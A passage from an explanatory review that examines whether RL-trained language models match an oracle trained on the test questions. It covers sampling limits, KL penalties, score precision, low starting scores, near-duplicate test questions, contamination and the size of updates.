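| GSM8K | Llama-3-8B | 87.45 | 88.40 | 1.07% |
| MATH | Llama-3-8B | 43.75 | 43.82 | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler | DAPO | 43.85 | 44.20 | 0.79% |
| DeepScaler | Llama-3-8B | 20.73 | 20.82 | 0.43% |
| HeadQA | DAPO | 67.10 | 67.78 | 1.00% |
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.85 | 78.05 | 0.26% |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3-8B | 78.22 | 78.45 | 0.29% |
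| MedQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 78.60 | 79.00 | 0.51% |
| MedQA | Llama-3-8B | 83.02 | 83.53 | 0.61% |
| LogiQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.33 | 71.11 | 1.10% |
| LogiQA | Llama-3-8B | 76.48 | 77.19 | 0.92% |

The oracle is ahead in all twelve comparisons, but only by a small amount. If training on the test made no difference, each comparison would be about as likely to favour the ordinarily trained model as the oracle, and all twelve would favour the oracle by chance about once in 4,000 times. So the advantage of training on the test is probably real, but it averages around half a percentage point in these settings.

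These repetitions are less informative than the main experiment because Chen and colleagues give neither starting scores nor confidence intervals for them. Llama-3-8B scored 20.73% on DeepScaler after ordinary training and 20.82% after training on the test. Without a starting score, it is unclear whether both kinds of training worked equally well or neither had any effect. Chen and colleagues also don't state the model size for the DAPO results. The scores on GSM8K and HeadQA resemble those of the 3-billion-parameter model in the main experiment, while the DeepScaler score is closer to that of the larger model.

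The researchers also varied two settings that control how the models select words during testing. Temperature controls how often a model picks less probable words, and top-p excludes the least probable ones. The OPG was between 0.27% and 0.36% on GSM8K and between 1.06% and 1.36% on MATH with temperatures of 0.7 and 0.9, and with top-p at 0.7 and 0.9. The OPG also stayed below 2% when they varied the strength of the KL penalty during training.

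In the main experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model had an OPG of −0.05% on MATH. Scores in the decoding tests are at a similar level, but the oracle leads by 0.75 to 1.02 points under all four settings. That lead is small but not negligible compared with the 5.2 points that the oracle gained in the main experiment. The tie on MATH may therefore be partly due to how the researchers sampled answers.

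### Evidence from other groups

As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published a direct replication or detailed critique of the experiment. The nearest independent test is in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which found that adding benchmark questions to a short run of reinforcement learning gave no significant gain over a run without them.

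Wang and Heckel used a different check that avoids the problem of unequal numbers of questions. They split MATH-500 at random into two equal halves, trained a range of models on one half and tested them on both. Each model first practised on a single question with a known answer, to learn the expected format, and then on the rest of that half with majority-vote rewards like those of Zuo and colleagues. The models got very similar scores on the two halves. When their scores on the unseen half are plotted against their scores on the practised half, the fitted line is only slightly below the line of equality.

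The halves are equal in size and similar in difficulty, so the difference between a model's two scores is a good estimate of how much practising on the questions helped. The difference was small, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' results on MATH. But under majority voting, a model that was consistently wrong about a question was rewarded for repeating its mistake, so these models had less to gain from practising on the test than an oracle that learns from correct answers.

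Months before Chen and colleagues directly measured the gap between ordinary training and practice on the test, an earlier result also implied that it was small. Zuo and colleagues report that models trained on test questions with majority-vote rewards scored about as well as existing models that others had trained by reinforcement learning on large labelled collections. The majority-vote models also came close to their oracle, which suggests that the ordinarily trained models did too. This inference is loose because the existing models differed in their training recipes as well as in their questions.

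None of this evidence covers the largest models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they worked mainly with the two Qwen2.5 models, plus one Llama model, and did not test the leading commercial systems. Nearly all their tasks are reasoning problems with short answers that a program can check. They say it is unclear whether the same pattern would appear in code generation or creative writing.

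## Is the oracle really an upper bound?

The oracle is an upper bound only in a narrow sense. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* describes the oracle trained by reinforcement learning as an upper bound on a model's ability to exploit the test. A model that had memorised the test would score close to 100%, but the 7-billion-parameter oracle scored 74.00% on MATH. It reached that score by training on the test questions with one recipe, which had particular settings and a limited number of updates, and another recipe might produce a higher score. Even under the same recipe, the ordinarily trained model scored slightly higher than the oracle in two of the eight main comparisons.

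### Why practice on the test leaves questions unsolved

One reason lies in the quantity that GRPO maximises, which Tan and colleagues write as

average over the attempts of [ρᵢ × Aᵢ − β × KL penalty],

where Aᵢ is the advantage of attempt i, ρᵢ corrects for changes in the model since it wrote the attempt, and β is the weight of the penalty. If all five attempts at a test question fail, every advantage is zero and only the KL penalty remains, which pulls the model back towards its starting point. The model never sees the correct answer, so it can't memorise it either.

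One success in five changes this. The average reward becomes 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of +2 and each failure gets −0.5. How often this happens depends on p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Chen and colleagues sampled each question five times in each of five passes, or 25 times in total. If p stays the same throughout, the chances are as follows.

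| Chance that one attempt succeeds | At least one success in 5 attempts | At least one success in 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 22% |
| 5% | 23% | 72% |
| 10% | 41% | 93% |
| 20% | 67% | 99.6% |

A question that the model solves once in a hundred attempts therefore has a 78% chance of never producing a rewarded attempt during the whole training run. If an attempt does succeed, the model gets one small update towards it, which is unlikely to make it memorise the answer.

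In practice, p changes during training because learning to solve some questions can help the model solve others. If p rose from 1% to 5% after the first pass, the chance of at least one success would be 66% instead of 22%. So for the hardest questions, what the model learns from other questions can matter more than whether the hardest ones are in its training data.

Most of the questions that the oracle gets wrong are probably not beyond the model altogether. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, in *MATH-Beyond*, report that existing base models solve nearly all of MATH-500 if they get enough attempts, for example 1,024 per question. A question that a model solves about once in 1,000 attempts counts as solved by that measure, but it has only a 2.5% chance of producing a reward in 25 attempts. (Whether reinforcement learning ever adds abilities that the starting model lacks is a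 separate dispute.)

Two experiments with majority-vote rewards also suggest that practice on test questions helps little when a model's starting score is too low. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) describes 30 steps of such training for Qwen and Llama models on several tests. In three combinations of model and test, the score rose by more than 20 points. In two others, one score rose from 1.5% to 1.8% and the other stayed at 0.8%.

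Zuo and colleagues divided MATH-500 into its five official difficulty levels and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on each. Training on the easiest level raised the model's score on those same questions from 25.9% to 71.2%, and training on the hardest raised it from 22.3% to 39.2%. Neither experiment is exactly equivalent to training an oracle, because the rewards came from a majority vote, which can be wrong, instead of from true labels.

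Missing rewards are a less convincing explanation for the oracle's score on the multiple-choice test HeadQA. If each question has four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, and at least one of 25 guesses is almost certain to be right. Yet the 7-billion-parameter oracle scored only 75.60%. The model may have been so confident in some wrong options that it almost never tried the right one. If not, something else in the training recipe must have limited its score.

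### Other limits in the recipe

One possible explanation is that the oracle's training stopped too early. If the MATH test had 500 questions, the oracle received only about 156 updates, while the ordinarily trained model would have received about 3,750 from the other 12,000 MATH problems.

Zuo and colleagues found that smaller and harder datasets need more passes. They used 10 passes for MATH-500, 30 for a set of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), and 80 for the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a harder competition. They trained on 32 attempts per question in each pass, so MATH-500 had 320 attempts per question. If a model has a 1% success rate on a question, it has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 320 attempts, compared with 22% in 25 attempts.

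The KL penalty may also limit memorisation, because it keeps the model close to its starting point. Chen and colleagues varied the penalty's weight on two tests. The table also includes the main runs with the 7-billion-parameter model, which had similar scores.

| Test | KL weight | Ordinary | Oracle | Oracle's lead in points | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.001 | 73.68 | 74.86 | 1.18 | 1.58% |
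| MATH | 0.01 (main run) | 74.04 | 74.00 | −0.04 | −0.05% |
| MATH | 0.05 | 73.65 | 73.86 | 0.21 | 0.28% |
| GSM8K | 0.001 | 90.58 | 91.33 | 0.75 | 0.82% |
| GSM8K | 0.01 (main run) | 91.72 | 91.87 | 0.15 | 0.16% |
| GSM8K | 0.05 | 91.24 | 91.47 | 0.23 | 0.25% |

On both tests, the oracle's lead is largest with the weakest penalty, as one would expect if the penalty restrains memorisation. The OPG therefore depends partly on a setting unrelated to the test, but the effect is small. Reducing the penalty weight from 0.05 to 0.001 raised the oracle's MATH score by one point, leaving it 25 points short of 100%. On GSM8K, the oracle scored slightly lower with the weakest penalty than with the strongest, and its lead grew only because the ordinary model's score fell further. Within this range, the penalty cannot be the main reason the oracle falls short of 100%. Chen and colleagues do not report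 a run without any penalty.

The choice of saved version, or checkpoint, may also have lowered the oracle's score. Chen and colleagues chose it by validation score but do not say where the validation questions came from. If the questions were separate from the test, this method would favour a checkpoint that does well on new questions and could discard a later one that had memorised more of the test. If they came from the test, it would favour checkpoints that happened to do well there, inflating the scores of both the oracle and the ordinarily trained model.

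The training algorithm also matters. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues built a toy problem with two actions that are equally good on average. REINFORCE, a standard algorithm, behaved as expected, but GRPO drifted towards whichever action the starting model already favoured. If GRPO has the same tendency in language models, it would work against rare correct answers, and an oracle trained with another algorithm might score higher on the same questions.

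Finally, the best evidence that 74% is not a ceiling is that related models scored higher. Using only majority votes on MATH-500, Zuo and colleagues raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B from 60.5% to 80.5%. Alibaba made the 7-billion-parameter starting model in the OPG experiments from this model. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports a MATH-500 score of 88.3% for OpenThinker, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained by SFT on long worked solutions. That is 14 points more than the oracle built from the same starting model. These scores come from different test set-ups, and OpenThinker could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, while the oracle trained with a limit of 4,096. Still, differences in scoring would have to be very large to explain these gaps entirely.

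Researchers could build a stronger oracle by training for longer, sampling more attempts and removing the KL penalty. But an oracle that scored 100% by memorising would be useless for measuring generalisation, because the OPG would then equal the ordinary model's error rate, which is 26% for the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH. The comparison is useful because both models follow the same recipe, so it estimates how much access to the test questions helps under that recipe, rather than the highest possible score.

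### Two other runs that researchers used as ceilings

Zuo and colleagues were more careful in April 2025, when they called their "RL (leakage)" run on MATH-500 an "empirical upper bound". They show it only as a learning curve and report no final score, so we can't tell exactly how small the difference is between it and their majority-vote method.

The difference may be small because true answers change the rewards only when the majority is wrong. If most attempts agree on the right answer, the two methods reward the same attempts. If no attempt is right, the true answers produce no advantage.

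Zuo and colleagues offer a further explanation, which they call a "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, the majority answer was initially right for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them differed from the majority answer and correctly received zero. But even when most rewards are correct, they can still reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose the correct answer is 5 and five attempts produce 3, 3, 7, 8 and 12. The last three correctly receive zero, but the two 3s are rewarded, so the update makes that wrong answer more likely. With true answers, all five would receive zero and the rewards would not change the model.

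In the same experiments, a model trained only on its own majority votes exceeded another supposed ceiling, the accuracy of its majority answers before training. On the AMC problems, the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model after training was more than 20 points above its initial majority score. This was possible because the votes improved as the model improved.

In March 2026, Tan and colleagues reported a result that looks like even stronger evidence against a ceiling, because their method for training text-to-image models beat a run that trained on the test. In their method, the model turns each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions about details such as the number, colour and position of objects. It then generates several images, and a frozen copy of the original model estimates how well each one satisfies the checklist. GRPO uses these estimates as rewards. The "RL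 leakage" run trained on the same test prompts for the same number of steps, but its rewards came from UnifiedReward, a separate model that other researchers had trained to judge images.

The checklist method scored higher than the leakage run on two benchmarks, TIIF-Bench and DPG-Bench, for all three image models. On a third, T2I-CompBench++, it scored higher in most of the eight categories and about the same in the rest. On TIIF-Bench, Janus-Pro-7B, which had the lowest starting score, improved from 65.68 to 71.08, and Qwen-Image, the strongest model, improved from 82.97 to 84.98.

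But this leakage run is not an oracle like the one in the OPG experiments, because an image prompt has no single correct answer to leak. Both methods had access to the test prompts, so the comparison shows which source of rewards worked better. UnifiedReward may give high scores to images that the benchmarks score poorly, in which case training on its scores would not maximise the benchmark score. Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced the frozen copy with a much larger judge of 235 billion parameters, and Janus-Pro-7B did worse in six of the eight categories. They suggest that a model learns best from feedback matched to its abilities, although a mismatch between the larger judge and the benchmark's scoring could also explain the result.

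### How precise are the scores?

The oracle's score is also an estimate, and the intervals that Chen and colleagues report understate its uncertainty. Those intervals come from scoring the same trained models repeatedly, so they leave out variation from the choice of test questions and the randomness of training.

The choice of questions matters when drawing conclusions about similar questions outside the test. For a single model that answers 74% of 500 questions correctly, the margin of error from the choice of questions alone can be as large as 3.8 points either way. Chen and colleagues' interval for the 7-billion-parameter oracle on MATH is ±0.68.

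Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise, because a question that both models get right, or both get wrong, does not affect the difference between them. Suppose that they disagree on 10% of 500 questions, or 50. If neither model is better, each disagreement is like a coin toss. The number of questions won by one model minus the number won by the other then has a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1 questions, which is 1.4% of the test. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, or about 2.8 points. In general,

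margin = 1.96 × √(share of questions with disagreement / number of questions).

On GSM8K, which has 1,319 questions, the margin of error would be 1.7 points if the models disagreed on 10% of the questions and 1.2 points if they disagreed on 5%. The 3-billion-parameter oracle's lead of 0.94 points is smaller than either, although it was the only lead in the main experiment for which the decoding intervals did not overlap. Measuring a difference to within half a point at 10% disagreement would take about 15,000 questions. Chen and colleagues report only average scores, so the actual rate of disagreement is unknown. Their evidence for a small gap comes from many comparisons that point the same way, and no single comparison is precise enough to distinguish a gap of zero from one of one point.

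Training also adds randomness, through the order of the questions and the attempts the model samples. If repeated training runs of the same model differed with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two single runs would have a further margin of error of 2.8 points. The real standard deviation could be larger or smaller, and measuring it requires repeated training. This randomness is a particular problem for an oracle, because an unlucky run would set the supposed upper bound too low.

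Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much scores change without any retraining. They evaluated nine models 20 times each on three mathematics tests, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024, where one question is worth 3.3 points. They varied much less on MATH-500, and the researchers found that averaging ten runs removes most of the noise even on small tests. By this standard, Chen and colleagues' ten evaluation runs are good practice.

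Hardware can affect scores too. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran one 1.5-billion-parameter model on five computing clusters, its AIME 2024 score varied by up to 8 points. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of graphics processors can alter a model's responses even if it always picks the most probable word. A tiny rounding difference early in a solution can lead to a different line of reasoning. This is probably a minor problem for the OPG experiments, because Chen and colleagues ran them all on a single server.

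### Starting scores that are too low

A low estimate of the starting score makes any kind of training look more effective. It inflates the oracle's gain but leaves the OPG unchanged, because the OPG doesn't depend on the starting model. An OPG near zero is only informative if the oracle's gain is real.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven well-known papers on reinforcement learning for language models. In most of them, the starting scores were well below those reported by the models' developers or independent testers. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when tested properly. The usual causes were mundane, such as an unsuitable prompt format, a limit on answer length, or a program that failed to recognise correct answers. Training can raise a score just by teaching a model to cope with such a set-up, and a better prompt might have the same effect.

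One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score from about 49% by 28.8 points with true answers and by 21.4 points with random rewards. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the model's starting score at 64.3%. If only the starting score was wrong, the two gains shrink to about 13.5 and 6 points. Zuo and colleagues reported an improvement from 46.7% to 83.4% for the same model. Measured from 64.3%, that gain would be 19 points instead of 37. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the model scored 82.9% in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests.

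A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations* pointed out a weakness in this arithmetic. A better test set-up might raise the scores before and after training by the same amount, leaving the gain unchanged. The authors agreed that all the models should ideally be retested in the same way, but said that, as far as they knew, the trained models had not been released. The commenter concluded only that the papers gave insufficient evidence for their claims, not that the claims were false.

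Hochlehnert and colleagues retested a number of released models under one set-up. OpenRS, a group of models trained by reinforcement learning, had originally shown gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but in the retest they were not significantly better than their starting model. Other gains held up, especially for models that had not yet been instruction-tuned. For example, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500. So underestimated starting scores can exaggerate the gains from reinforcement learning, but they don't explain all of them.

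The starting scores in the OPG experiments also look low. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) and Hochlehnert and colleagues both give higher scores for the same 7-billion-parameter model. The score from Hochlehnert and colleagues is for MATH-500, and the other scores may come from different test sets and prompts.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, in the OPG experiments | 68.80 | 88.40 |
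| Untrained, according to Alibaba | 75.5 | 91.6 |
| Untrained, in the independent retest | 77.1 | not tested |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 74.04 | 91.72 |
| After training on the test (oracle) | 74.00 | 91.87 |

On MATH, both outside measurements of the untrained model are higher than the oracle's score. On GSM8K, Alibaba's figure is within 0.3 points of the oracle's. The commenter's objection applies here too, since Chen and colleagues' set-up may have lowered all of their scores equally. But the oracle's gains of 5.2 and 3.5 points may also come largely from learning to answer in the expected form. The ordinarily trained model could learn the form just as well from other questions, and the gap between it and the oracle would then be close to zero whether or not its mathematical skill had generalised. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* gives another reason to expect small gains in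 mathematical skill. Alibaba had already put the model through two stages of reinforcement learning, one that included mathematics problems with checked answers and one that used GRPO.

HeadQA, where the oracles gained most, has no comparable outside measurement, but its starting scores are odd. The model with 7 billion parameters scored 52.24% before training, below the 54.96% of the model with 3 billion, yet it was 8 points ahead after both were trained on the test. A larger model from the same family would normally know more medicine, so the 7-billion-parameter model's low starting score may reflect trouble with the answer format. Rescoring the original version of that model with a few worked examples in the prompt would show how much of its 23-point gain required training.

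## Why does training on ordinary data do as well as training on the test?

There are at least five possible explanations, and more than one may be true. The model may have learned the task, so that training on the test adds nothing. The training set may contain near-copies of the test questions. Reinforcement learning may mostly bring out abilities that the starting model already had, in which case almost any suitable questions would bring them out. The test may have been in the starting model's pre-training data. Or reinforcement learning may change a model too little for it to store many answers.

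The runs on smaller training sets in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* help separate these explanations. The table, calculated from the published scores, gives the share of the oracle's gain that the 7-billion-parameter model recovered when trained on a random part of each training set.

| Test | 10% of the training set | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 93% | 86% | 82% | 101% |
| GSM8K | 10% | 34% | 79% | 96% |
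| DeepScaler | 92% | 92% | 103% | 96% |
| HeadQA | 89% | 88% | 95% | 98% |

On GSM8K, the model needed most of the training set to match the oracle, but on the other three tests a tenth was nearly enough. A single explanation is therefore unlikely to fit all four tests, although each figure comes from one training run.

### The model has learned the task as the benchmark defines it

A benchmark's training and test questions usually come from the same source, so they call for the same skills. If the training set has enough examples of each skill, a model can learn from them everything the test requires except the answers to particular questions. An oracle, which is trained on the test itself, has little chance to memorise those answers in five passes of GRPO, so it ends up with the same skills and about the same score as a model trained on the training set.

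The results in the GSM8K row look like this kind of learning. The share recovered rises steadily as the training set grows. The 3-billion-parameter model shows a similar rise, recovering nothing with a tenth of the training set, 79% with half and 81% with all of it. But a smaller training set also meant fewer updates, so part of the rise may come from longer training. With a tenth of the problems, the model received about 230 updates, compared with about 410 for the oracle.

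A model may learn something much narrower than the name of the benchmark suggests. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know or believe. The models improved a great deal on the benchmarks they trained on. On OpenToM, which was kept out of training, they scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, while the untrained model scored 59.2% when prompted to reason step by step. Training on ExploreToM lowered one model's score on another benchmark, FANToM, from 27% to 14.5%. An oracle for ExploreToM might well have shown a gap near zero, but that would not have meant that the model had learned theory of mind in general.

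A new test of the same kind could check this explanation. If the ordinarily trained model did worse on new questions of the same type and difficulty, it had not learned the task even in the benchmark's narrow sense. Because nobody can match difficulty exactly, the fairest comparison would also train an oracle on the new questions. A lower score for both models would suggest that the new test is harder, while a lower score for the ordinary model alone would be evidence that it had not learned the task.

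### The training set contains near-copies of the test questions

If a benchmark contains the same problem several times with different names or numbers, a random split will put some versions in the training set and others in the test set. A model can then train on another version of a test question and do about as well as if it had trained on the question itself. Chen and colleagues mean something close to this by "structural redundancy", and in their conclusion they also blame the homogeneity of the data.

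Training and test sets can overlap heavily without anyone intending it. In *RLiD*, Ziyi Chen, Yan Zhang and colleagues (2026), who are not the Chen and colleagues behind the OPG, trained models to play Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The model saw a picture of a small board with one box and chose one of four moves. A program generated each board from a random seed. The usual benchmark uses different seeds to keep training and test apart, but different seeds can produce the same board. The 65,535 training seeds produced only 21,495 distinct boards, which included 104 of the 124 distinct boards among the benchmark's 128 puzzles. If rotated and mirrored boards count as copies, 122 of the 128 puzzles matched a training board.

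The researchers then built a second test of 1,024 puzzles, leaving out every board that appeared in the training pool, the benchmark or the set used to choose checkpoints. They compared three ways of training.

| Training | Usual benchmark | Filtered test | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 83.7% | 76.7% | 7.0 |
| Imitation of a model that reads the board as text | 83.1% | 75.2% | 7.9 |
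| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 85.9% | 81.2% | 4.7 |

Every score fell, as expected if the models had benefited from repeated boards. However, Ziyi Chen and colleagues warn that the drop does not measure memorisation alone. To find 1,024 acceptable puzzles, they checked 5,881 and rejected 4,828 that matched a training board. The accepted boards are ones the generator rarely produces, and they may be harder or simply unfamiliar in style.

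The overlap also includes boards that the models could have practised on but probably never saw in training. A standard run drew 32 puzzles in each of 200 iterations, or 6,400 draws from about 65,000 seeds. A board that only three seeds produce had roughly a 27% chance of turning up. More common boards had a better chance, but many of the benchmark's boards probably never appeared. Of the 1,024 puzzles that passed the filter, 728 are still rotated or mirrored copies of training boards. The real effect of near-copies could therefore be smaller or larger than the drop of 4.7 to 7.9 points.

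No similar count is available for the benchmarks in the OPG experiments, but the results from smaller training sets give some indirect evidence. If every test question had exactly one near-copy in the training set, and only practising on that copy helped, then training on a random tenth of the data would recover about 10% of the oracle's gain, because it would contain a tenth of the copies. This happened on GSM8K with 10% of the data, although the shares recovered with 20% and 50% were higher than this account predicts. On MATH, DeepScaler and HeadQA, a tenth of the data recovered around 90% of the gain, so single copies cannot be the main reason there.

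Near-copies of test questions in the training set could still explain those three results if each question had many of them. If every question had 20, a random tenth of the training set would contain at least one near-copy of 88% of the questions. But near-copies that numerous are little more than other examples of the same kind of problem, and a model that learns from them has arguably learned the task as the benchmark defines it.

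A more direct test is to replace near-copies of the test questions in the training set with other questions, keeping the amount of training the same. If the gap to the oracle remained near zero, near-copies would not be the cause.

### Reinforcement learning brings out what the starting model can already do

A starting model may be able to solve a problem but succeed only some of the time, because it sometimes skips steps, strays from the problem or gives its answer in a form the checker rejects. GRPO rewards the successful attempts, which makes good habits more frequent. Because these habits are much the same for every question of a given type, training on other questions would work about as well as training on the test, and a small number of either would be enough. The MATH, DeepScaler and HeadQA rows fit this explanation well.

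The best-known evidence for it comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared starting models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They measured pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts is right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but as k grew, the starting models caught up and then overtook them.

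Both results can hold at once. Suppose a starting model solves each of two questions in 30% of its attempts, and after training it always solves one and never solves the other. Its average score for a single attempt rises from 30% to 50%. But with 100 attempts at each question, the starting model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would still solve only one. Training has made the model more reliable but reduced the range of questions it can solve.

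Pass@k can overstate a model's ability, because enough attempts will sometimes produce a right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one. Yue and colleagues read some of the rare correct solutions to hard questions and found valid reasoning in most of them, so luck does not explain the whole result.

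Two experiments suggest that the content of the training data can matter little. Yiping Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single mathematics problem. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, about the same as after training on roughly 1,200 problems. One problem cannot teach a model mathematics, so most of this gain must come from abilities or habits the model already had. Some of the gain probably comes from learning to present answers properly. The random rewards in *Spurious Rewards* also raised MATH-500 scores, though probably by less than first reported. This effect was strong in Qwen models and largely absent in other families such as Llama.

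#### Evidence from inside the models

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for signs of the same process in the models' internal activity. They took two starting models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, and trained one copy of each by SFT and another by reinforcement learning on the same mathematics-only data. They compared the copies using a sparse crosscoder, a small additional network that represents the activity of several models with one shared list of features. A feature is a recurring pattern of activity, and only a few are active at any moment. The crosscoder converts the models' activity into feature strengths, then uses these to approximate each model's activity, with separate weights for each model.

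The sizes of those weights show which model a feature belongs to. For one feature, the measure is

ratio = weights for the trained model / (weights for the starting model + weights for the trained model).

A ratio of 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally, and a ratio near 1 means that only the trained model uses it. Most features had ratios close to 0.5 after either kind of training. SFT produced many features with ratios above 0.8 and pushed a number of the starting model's features close to 0, whereas reinforcement learning produced few at either extreme. A single crosscoder covering the starting model and both trained copies showed the same pattern, and Shi and colleagues found a similar contrast in a Llama model.

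The researchers looked for features that might explain why training on mathematics had also improved the models' answers to general-knowledge questions. For each of five multiple-choice tests, they collected the questions that the starting model got wrong and the reinforcement-learned model got right. They kept only the features that were more active in the reinforcement-learned model than in the starting model on all five sets of questions. This left 50 features for the 4-billion-parameter model and 16 for the other. Switching these features off made the reinforcement-learned models fail on 14% to 46% of the selected questions. Strengthening them in the starting models, without any training, corrected their answers to 13% to 56% of them. Shi and colleagues conclude that the starting model has the necessary knowledge but fails to use it.

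The interventions are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers tested them only on questions the starting model got wrong, so no change to its answers could lower its score. If a disturbance made it switch to another option at random, it would get a third of four-option questions right and a quarter of five-option ones. Most of the ten reported improvements are close to these levels or below them. The clearest exception is SciQ, a science test, where Qwen2.5-7B answered 56% of the selected questions correctly. Strengthening the same number of randomly chosen features would show how much of the improvement depends on which features are strengthened.

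The test scores also suggest that the models already had the abilities before training. Qwen3-4B-Base initially scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, about the same as random guessing among five options. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, it scored 50.5%. Mathematics problems contain little common-sense knowledge, so the model probably already had the knowledge but could not show it in that test's format. Qwen2.5-7B started at 77.6% on the same test and gained nothing.

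#### Evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities

In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier experiments stopped too soon. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles, and periodically reset the frozen copy used for the KL penalty. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the starting model had not solved in any of its attempts. The largest improvements came on tasks where the starting model had been weakest. But on some mathematics tests, pass@k for large k stayed the same or fell, as Yue and colleagues had found.

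The two groups' results are compatible if long training on varied tasks can build new abilities, while short training on familiar ones mostly makes a model more reliable. The main OPG runs are closer to the second case, because they made only five passes over their questions and three of the four benchmarks were mathematics. MATH-500 could not have revealed a new ability, because base models can already solve nearly all of it.

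If a model trained on ordinary data solved questions that the starting model never solves, even in thousands of attempts, the claim that training only brings out existing abilities would be wrong for those questions. Researchers would have to check the reasoning as well as the answers to rule out lucky guesses.

### The starting model has already seen the test

The web pages used for pre-training may include a test's questions and answers. If so, the model trained on ordinary data has already been partly trained on the test. It may not produce the memorised answers reliably at first, but reinforcement learning on any mathematics problems could make it do so more often. Training directly on the test would then add little.

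Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found strong signs of such contamination in a model closely related to the ones in the OPG experiments. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word for about 55% of the questions, and often gave the right answer despite having seen only part of the question. Llama-3.1-8B completed fewer than 4%. Qwen completed none of the questions in a collection published after Qwen2.5 was released. On newly generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in any training data, only correct rewards, not random ones, produced steady improvement. Some of the benefit that other groups had found from random rewards on MATH-500 may therefore have come from memorised answers.

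Chen and colleagues rejected this possibility, arguing that the fine-tuned models did so much better than the starting models that the results must reflect normal training. This argument does not work, because *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* found that GRPO can increase a contaminated model's advantage on a leaked test. A gain over the starting model could come from new skill, better use of old skill, or stored answers that the model has become more likely to give.

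Other results limit how much contamination can explain. The gap on MATH was also small for Llama-3-8B (though that run has no published starting score), and Wu and colleagues found little sign that a closely related Llama model had memorised that test. There is also some evidence of improvement on questions that were certainly new. Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, before the 2025 AIME competition. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on that competition from one of the 30 questions to four (3.3% to 13.3%). Memorised answers cannot explain this rise, but three extra questions are weak evidence.

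The most direct test of the contamination explanation would be to train an oracle on questions written after the starting model's data collection ended. If ordinary training still gave a large gain and still matched the oracle, that would show the gap can be near zero without contamination.

### The update carries little information

An oracle can do better by memorising only if its training stores something about the particular test questions. How much it can store depends on the size of the update, the difference between the trained model's parameters and the starting model's. In reinforcement learning, the right-or-wrong reward for an attempt carries at most one bit of information (the answer to one yes-or-no question), far less than a worked solution. The GSM8K oracle made about 33,000 attempts, so its rewards carried at most about 33,000 bits in total.

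Under this limit, rewards can carry up to 25 bits per question. A typical GSM8K answer is a small whole number that would take perhaps 10 bits to record, so rewards could in principle convey the answers if the model tried the right ones. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that a useful update can be small in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen2.5 model of about 8 billion parameters to 91% on GSM8K by adjusting only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. On harder tests, including AIME and MATH-500, they kept 90% of the improvement with a thousandth of the usual number of trained parameters. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance.

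The GSM8K figure is not very impressive, because Alibaba reports 91.6% for its own instruction-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter model. The 13 numbers may mainly have brought out abilities the model already had. If so, the small size of the update and the model's existing abilities are parts of the same explanation, because bringing out an ability takes less information than building one.

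#### How the length of an update limits memorisation

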